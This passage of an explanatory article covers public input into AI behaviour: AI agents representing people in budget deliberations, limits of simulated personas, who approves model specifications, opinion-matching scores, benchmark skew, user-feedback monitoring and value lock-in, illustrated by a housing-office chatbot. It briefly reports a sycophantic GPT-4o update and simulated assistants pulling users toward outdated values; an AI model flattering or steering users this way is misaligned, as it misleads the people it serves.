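| The least cooperative setting instead of the most | About 3.1 points |
| Stating preferences as numbers | 2.5 points |
| Speaking last instead of first | 1.8 points |

The first two figures assume the effect is the same at every step of the scale. A long-winded agent gains more than half as much as a person gains by being represented at all. In a separate test with models from five companies, agents built on Claude had the most influence and those built on Mistral's model had the least. A landlord with a better model and some advice on prompting could have more say than a tenant without either, even though each has one agent and one message per round.

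### How people rated their agents

The researchers then had 746 Americans each try three processes in random order. In one, an agent interviewed them and spoke for them. In another, they joined the discussion themselves. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. People were most satisfied when they took part directly and least satisfied with the single model.

Anthis and colleagues report that the agents recovered 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation. The study had more than one measure of satisfaction, and the recovered share depends on which one is used. The table gives each process's lead over the single model in standard deviations:

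| Measure | Agents' lead | Direct participation's lead | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Direct comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

For perceived fairness, the agents recovered 82 percent of the gap.

In direct participation, each person talked with four AI agents playing personas rather than with other people, and one participant complained that it was hard to keep up with the agents. The experiment did not compare this format with a meeting of real people. The researchers did ask participants which they would prefer, and opinion split evenly.

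Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately. But one felt their agent had been "steamrolled", and people whose agents were set to be less cooperative liked the process more, compared with taking part themselves. If everybody noticed this, they would all ask for less cooperative agents, and the discussions might become worse for everyone. Anthis and colleagues suggest speaking budgets, which limit how often an agent may contribute, but nobody has tested whether these would help. Eighty percent of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

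### Why simulated people cannot replace real ones

A tenant whom an agent has interviewed can check what the agent said and dismiss it, but nobody can do this when a model has made the tenant up.

Invented participants are also likely to reflect the leanings of the model that plays them. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the model's leanings as a debate went on. Their first trial had a related problem. The invented participants reached agreement at the first opportunity 1,000 times in a row, which a real group of strangers would be very unlikely to do. A developer who consulted only invented participants could mistake a model's habits for public consensus.

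Personas also lack knowledge that nobody has written down. A tenant may know that her building's caretaker reports subletters to the landlord, so a rule advising tenants to call the caretaker would be dangerous. No persona will mention this unless someone has told the model.

Even perfectly accurate personas would have no authority to consent for the people they simulate. A public vote gives a rule some legitimacy because the people who must live with it had a chance to reject it. Predicting that they would have accepted the rule doesn't give them that chance, just as a reliable opinion poll can't replace an election.

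Agents that represent real people avoid part of this problem, but those people miss the discussion. In the experiment, participants shifted an average of 15.4 percentage points of their own budgets after taking part directly and 13.9 after being represented, a modest difference. But an agent keeps arguing for what the person it represents thought during the interview, even when another speaker's argument would have changed that person's mind.

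Agents seem most useful where people could not take part anyway. Anthis and colleagues mention technical subjects and decisions that depend on confidential information. The housing office could not show tenants each other's complaints, but it might let their agents read the complaints while discussing a rule about repeat offenders. The researchers recommend using agents to extend human participation rather than replace it. The housing office would do this by letting tenants read the discussion, correct their agents and vote on the result.

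### Who should have the last word

OpenAI writes that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, yet its staff approve every change to the Model Spec. Its reasons for keeping approval in-house are partly good.

Safety is the best reason for a developer to depart from public input. Participants saw one conversation at a time, while a developer can see patterns across millions. Some rules, such as a ban on helping to build a bomb, also protect people who aren't in the conversation, and a vote shouldn't be able to override them. OpenAI reserves its non-overridable rules mainly for catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, breaches of the law and attempts to undermine the order in which a model follows instructions.

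A developer can also reject a proposal for legal or technical reasons, but should have to name the law or the technical obstacle, since "not feasible" can mean that the proposal would cost more than the company wants to spend. Laws and technical obstacles can change, as the rule about reporting crimes shows, and a rejected proposal may then be worth reconsidering.

The problem with all these reasons is that the company itself judges whether they apply, and it has a stake in the answer. OpenAI's internal review weighed people's preferences against both safety and the company's existing product plans, and one of the Spec's three stated goals is to maintain the company's "license to operate". Outsiders can't tell which consideration was decisive unless the company gives a reason for each refusal. The same problem arises with experts the company picks.

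Publishing a model's specification helps somewhat. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that developers can revise a published specification in response to public input, and that parents who dislike how a model is meant to treat children can choose another one. But nothing obliges a developer to respond. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, observe that there is still little independent guidance on how to write specifications.

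The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, asks Anthropic to consult at least Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at the company, and the latest version of Claude Opus before any change to the constitution. Anthropic would also announce publicly whenever it overrode either of them. Neither is a member of the public, but the same duty could apply to the results of a survey or a citizens' assembly. The company would still make the final decision, but ignoring public input would be more embarrassing.

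The public could safely have a veto over changes to some rules. In the Model Spec, OpenAI promises never to use hidden instructions to make ChatGPT less objective, and not to optimise its answers for revenue. These promises restrict the company rather than its users, so requiring public consent to weaken them would create no obvious danger. It would also give people power where the company's interests are most likely to differ from theirs.

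The housing office has a simpler task because it answers to an elected council and has a manageable number of tenants. Its lawyers could strike out any rule that is illegal or unsafe, as long as they publish their reason beside the tenants' original wording. Tenants would then see each final rule with a few answers that the chatbot gives under it, and could send a rule back before it takes effect. For example, the tenant who asked for a less frightening chatbot would see from these answers that it no longer warns anyone about eviction.

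## Testing whether a finished system represents its stakeholders

Suppose the housing office has consulted tenants, corrected its graph and published its rules, and its chatbot is ready to launch. To find out whether the chatbot represents the people who will depend on it, the office needs four separate tests, because a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

| Test | What the housing office would check |
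|---|---|
| Coverage | Whether the graph and the test questions include people who rent without a contract |
| Opinion match | Whether the chatbot's answers on contested questions resemble tenants' own |
| Needs in use | Whether a tenant who asks about a broken boiler ends up with heating |
| Influence | Whether anything a tenant said changed a rule, a label or an answer |

A chatbot could contain detailed information about informal renting, express the same low opinion of slow landlords as tenants do, and still fail to help Miriam with her letter. It could also do well on coverage, opinions and needs because the staff guessed correctly, even if the workshops made no difference.

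### Scoring a match with public opinion

Researchers have worked most on opinion matching, because polls supply ready-made questions and thousands of human answers. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, to nine language models. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer, and compared these probabilities with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it. For a question with *N* answers in order, the score is

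$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

*W* is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average number of steps people's answers would have to move along the scale to match the model's. A perfect match scores 1.

Suppose the office asks tenants how much they trust their landlord to make repairs. Forty percent say "a great deal", 30 percent "a fair amount", 20 percent "not much" and 10 percent "not at all". The chatbot always says "a fair amount". To match it, 40 percent of the answers must move one step down the scale, 20 percent one step up and 10 percent two steps up:

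$$W = 0.4 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.8, \qquad \text{score} = 1 - \frac{0.8}{3} \approx 0.73$$

A score of 0.73 sounds like agreement with about three-quarters of tenants, but 70 percent of them chose a different answer. The formula gives partial credit for near misses. This is reasonable, since "a great deal" is closer to "a fair amount" than to "not at all", but it has odd results:

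| The chatbot's answers | Score |
|---|---|
| The same percentages as the tenants' | 1.00 |
| Each answer equally often | 0.83 |
| Always "a fair amount" | 0.73 |
| Always "a great deal", the most popular answer | 0.67 |
| Always "not at all" | 0.33 |

Picking answers at random scores higher than always giving the most popular one. The average also hides the tenants who don't trust their landlord at all. A chatbot that always says "a fair amount" scores 0.33 when compared with those tenants alone.

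### From the first models to recent ones

Santurkar and colleagues found that the opinions of nine language models matched those of the US public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Training on human feedback made the match worse and shifted it towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. One model trained this way gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent. All nine models matched people aged 65 and over, widowed people and Mormons poorly. Ada, one of the smallest models, was the best match for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, but probably only because it spread its probability over the answers, which raises the score used to measure the match.

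Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the idea to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from two international surveys. They used a different measure of similarity, which ignores the order of the answers. They tested one Anthropic model, and its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. When it was asked in Russian, its answers were not closest to those of Russians.

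Telling the model to answer as a Russian brought its answers closer to Russians' answers on average, but it also exaggerated some of their views. When asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74 percent, although only about 31 percent of Russians chose that answer. A score averaged over many questions can therefore improve while the model stereotypes people on some of them.

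For more recent models, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used the European Social Survey, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They put its questions on values to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, 20 times each, and took each model's most common answer. Average scores ranged from 0.581 for GPT-5.5 to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7. (Their formula divides by the number of answers instead of the largest possible distance, so the chatbot that always says "a fair amount" would score 0.80 with it.)

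The models were a better match for richer, better educated and less religious people. The largest gap, 0.09, was between Sweden and Bulgaria, and differences in the two populations' make-up, such as age or income, did not explain it. The match was 0.04 higher for people living comfortably on their income than for those finding it very difficult. These gaps are consistent but small. On a five-point question, 0.04 is a fifth of a step and 0.09 is less than half a step.

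Claude Opus 4.7's lead also calls for some caution, because it and Mistral's large model, which came second, tended to answer at the middle of the scale, which is never very far from any respondent's answer. Wightman and colleagues also left out eight questions that at least one model would not answer, several of them on controversial subjects. This makes the comparison between models fair but removes questions on which groups of people may differ most.

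### Why a survey may not predict a conversation

Researchers can ask a model to answer a survey question on behalf of a group, or to estimate the percentage of the group that would give each answer. The estimates usually match surveys better. However, *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) found that the two methods gave different top answers on 37 percent of questions from the World Values Survey, averaged over three open models. A model that estimates a group's views accurately may therefore still give users different answers when it speaks for that group.

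The estimates can also score well by accident. Mongolia ranked second out of 66 countries and regions in how closely it matched OLMo 3.1, a model trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread nearly evenly over the options, and the model's estimates are fairly even too. Liu and colleagues propose a weighted mixture of the two methods, which raised agreement with the model's actual top answer from 72 to 96 percent and fitted people's opinions only slightly worse. The mixture makes the score a better measure of the model's answers but does not change those answers.

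Even a model's own survey answers are a limited guide, because people rarely ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions. They describe a situation, mention who they are and ask what to do. A chatbot might "strongly agree" that tenants deserve legal protection but then advise a frightened tenant to wait another week. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that nobody designed these surveys for language models.

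Survey-based tests also treat each question separately. Suppose half of a group wants both stricter inspections and more evictions of noisy neighbours, and the other half wants neither. A model that answers each question yes or no at random, independently and with equal probability, matches the group's split on both questions, but half of its pairs of answers are ones that nobody in the group would give. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) therefore also compares how answers to different questions correlate.

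The housing office would learn more by putting 50 real tenants' questions to the chatbot several times each and asking tenants from each group whether they could accept the advice. It should also ask what the answers leave out, since a model's answers can all favor the same view.

### Whether matching opinion is the right aim

A group's opinions can't show whether a system states the law correctly, and on questions of value, a system that matched those opinions perfectly would also reproduce the group's prejudices. A perfect match with everyone is impossible, because no single set of answers can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. Santurkar and colleagues offer their measure as a way to find problems and warn developers against optimising it indiscriminately.

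A low score for one group is a good reason to read an advice chatbot's answers to that group's questions. If the chatbot scores much lower for tenants without contracts than for other tenants, its answers may be based on the assumption that everyone can safely complain to the city. The answers may also just be less pessimistic than those tenants are, which would not be a fault.

### Gaps in the tests themselves

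Coverage audits usually examine what a system contains, as Kronk's did for Wikidata, but the questions used to test a system can also leave people out. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025) examined 30 widely used tests of whether models can answer questions or understand a text. All but one were only in English, and the exception, XQuAD, was translated from an English test.

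Many of the questions concern a narrow range of people, places and topics. The questions in one test, DROP, are about passages on American football and history. In another, CommonsenseQA, 179 questions contain "he", "man" or "his", and 49 contain "she", "woman", "her" or "hers". Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 tests with enough data. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, 56 percent of the locations the researchers could identify were in the United States.

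Readers can rarely find out who wrote or checked the questions. People annotated 29 of the 30 tests, but for 17 of these the papers give no demographic information. None of the papers reports the annotators' age, gender or ethnicity, so Kraft and colleagues could not test whether the annotators' backgrounds explain the skew. They also identified people and places through Wikidata, so they did not count those without an entry there.

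The skew matters less when a model is given the text it is asked about, such as a football report, because the subject then affects the result less than in a test of what the model has learned. Developers have also moved on to harder tests since Kraft and colleagues chose theirs in 2024, but the harder tests aren't necessarily more representative.

A skewed test can make a skewed model look better than a fair one. Suppose 90 of a test's 100 questions concern tenants with ordinary leases and 10 concern people without contracts:

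| | Correct on ordinary leases | Correct on no contract | Score on this test | Score if half the questions concerned each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | 95% | 50% | 90.5% | 72.5% |
| Chatbot Y | 90% | 90% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The office would buy chatbot X, and a developer who keeps whichever version scores highest would build more chatbots like it. Kraft concludes in her dissertation that such tests both conceal and encourage bias. Publishing a score for each group would reveal the problem, but only if the test included far more than ten questions about the smaller group.

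### Evaluation from public feedback

A test that experts write in advance can only find failures they thought of. To find others, evaluators have to hear from people who have used the system or been affected by it. *Who is the public?* (Jessica Dai, 2026) describes three groups that could supply this feedback, each with its own blind spot.

Users' conversations and posts show what people do with a chatbot when no researcher is watching, but not why they asked or what happened afterwards. Recruited participants can answer those questions, but in a more artificial setting, and low pay may affect who takes part. Dai notes that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states. An evaluator can also invite reports from anyone, which reveals problems nobody asked about, but only from people who come forward.

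Users' posts can give early warning of problems with a system. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used software to sort 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT by topic and track how common each topic was. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, or feeling attached to it, began to increase soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Their monitoring method could have raised an alarm by that October, six months before an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o made its behaviour a public issue. They designed the method knowing what had happened, so a better test will be whether it detects new problems.

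How often people use a system for something is also a poor guide to how much that use matters to them. In the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, at least 30 percent of Reddit complaints about the change involved emotional support or attachment, although OpenAI had estimated that such uses made up about 2 percent of messages. People post when they are upset, so the 30 percent doesn't measure how many users were harmed, but a developer who ranked needs by message count would have missed this one. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, white and educated, so developers can learn little about anyone else from their posts.

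In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose a more systematic approach in which people report bad experiences with one system, an organisation looks for patterns, and certain patterns trigger action. They base this on the US database of suspected vaccine side effects. Doctors had noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, but only an analysis of many reports showed that the risk was concentrated in younger men. By contrast, the US consumer finance regulator forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply, but the researchers know of no wider enforcement resulting from the complaints as a whole.

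OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within about a week, after users complained publicly. But that fault was easy to demonstrate and often funny, which helped the complaints spread. If a housing chatbot gives wrong advice only to people who sublet, their complaints are unlikely to spread the same way.

A pattern in the reports still needs careful interpretation, because some groups report more readily than others. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, show what follows if the evaluator can put a limit on that difference:

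$$\text{group's harm relative to average} \geq \frac{\text{share of reports} \,/\, \text{share of users}}{b}$$

Here *b* is the largest factor by which the group's reports per harmful event could exceed the average. Suppose people without contracts make up 8 percent of the chatbot's users but 14 percent of reports, so they are over-represented by a factor of 1.75. If they report at most 1.25 times as readily as others, they suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often.

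In practice, these tenants are more likely to stay silent. If they report half as readily as the average tenant, even a proportionate 8 percent of reports would mean they suffer twice the average harm. The office may not know either number. It would need to ask a tenants' group to estimate how many stay silent, and preferably let that group collect the reports, because frightened tenants are more likely to trust the group than the city.

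Who collects reports also affects what happens to them. A developer can fix a fault directly but may ignore an embarrassing one, while an outside body can only press the developer to fix it. Companies already put feedback forms beside their chatbots' answers, but *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* argues that a lack of standards limits what they can do with the results.

None of these methods shows whether a need was met. To find out, the office should contact a sample of users from each group a month later and ask whether the repair happened. It should also speak to tenants who tried the chatbot once and gave up, and to those who never tried it.

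### From a tenant's words to a changed answer

The list of open and settled decisions that the office wrote before consulting anybody keeps it from counting suggestions it already agreed with as successes for participation. To test influence, the office then gives each suggestion a number, and records who did what about it and why. A few hypothetical entries might look like this:

| What a tenant said | What the office did | What changed |
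|---|---|---|
| "Nobody told me an inspector could get me evicted" | Added a rule about warnings | 46 of 50 test answers now include the warning, up from 3 |
| "I'm not an 'unauthorised occupant'" | Renamed the category | Every entry that used the old name |
| "Publish which landlords ignore complaints" | Referred it to the city council | Nothing yet |

The first entry requires running the same questions several times with the rule and several times without it, because a chatbot's wording varies between runs. For dataset labels, the office can remove one group's votes and count how many labels change, if it has kept the individual votes. One person's vote usually affects a trained model too little to detect. A developer can instead train a second model without a whole group's votes and compare the two, though this is expensive.

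Good records make it easier for outsiders to check whether a system represents its stakeholders. The ten teams in OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), which tested ways for the public to help set rules for AI, documented their methods on "process cards" and recorded what happened each time in "run reports". The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) numbered the six recommendations from a public consultation and included OpenAI's response in the same report, so readers can compare the two. However, a company's response doesn't prove that it changed anything.

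The office should then take the results back to the people who took part, a step OpenAI omitted when it turned survey answers into proposals for its Model Spec. Each tenant could compare answers from before and after the change and say whether the new ones reflect what she meant. Satisfied people are more likely to come back for this meeting, so the office should also report how many did not return and telephone some of them.

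### How often to ask again

Many of the grant teams found that public opinion changed frequently, even from day to day. OpenAI concludes that a process should be thorough enough to find people's more lasting values, and sensitive or frequent enough to detect real changes. OpenAI gives no figures for the daily changes, and values probably do not change that fast. Some of the change may come from different people answering each day, or from people who had no settled opinion.

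Chance alone can produce a sizeable shift in measured support. If 60 percent of 200 tenants support a rule in March and 52 percent of another 200 do in April, the 8-point drop is within the margin of error of about 10 points, so support may not have changed. Asking some of the same people twice within two weeks, as in the consistency checks on annotators, would show how large a change the office can ignore.

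Over years, norms do change, and a system that learned people's values once will fall behind. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate people who each have a personal AI assistant. At every step, the assistant updates its picture *M* of the user's values *V*:

$$M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda V_t$$

If a user's values drift steadily, the assistant's picture of them stays 1/λ steps behind. With λ = 0.1 and one step a month, the picture is ten months out of date. In the simulation, the assistant also pulls the user back towards this old picture, and people use an assistant more when it agrees with them. The user and the assistant can therefore keep agreeing while both lose touch with changed circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in, and find that the risk is lower when the assistant adapts how strongly it holds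 to its picture of the user.

The simulation assumes that there is a pull towards old values and that some values suit the circumstances best. The results show how lock-in could happen, but not how likely or how strong it would be. They also concern assistants that learn continuously. A chatbot with fixed rules learns nothing from its users between consultations, so somebody has to consult them again to update it.

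People seem to want regular updates. In one grant team's discussions, 85 percent of participants on average supported a clause saying that the chosen policy should be updated regularly. For the housing office, a short survey each year and a full workshop every few years would probably be enough to track tenants' general values. The office should also consult tenants straight away if eviction law changes, if it gets a new supplier, or if reports from one group suddenly rise. It should rerun its 50 test questions whenever the supplier updates the model, because an update could remove the warning about eviction even if tenants' views haven't changed.
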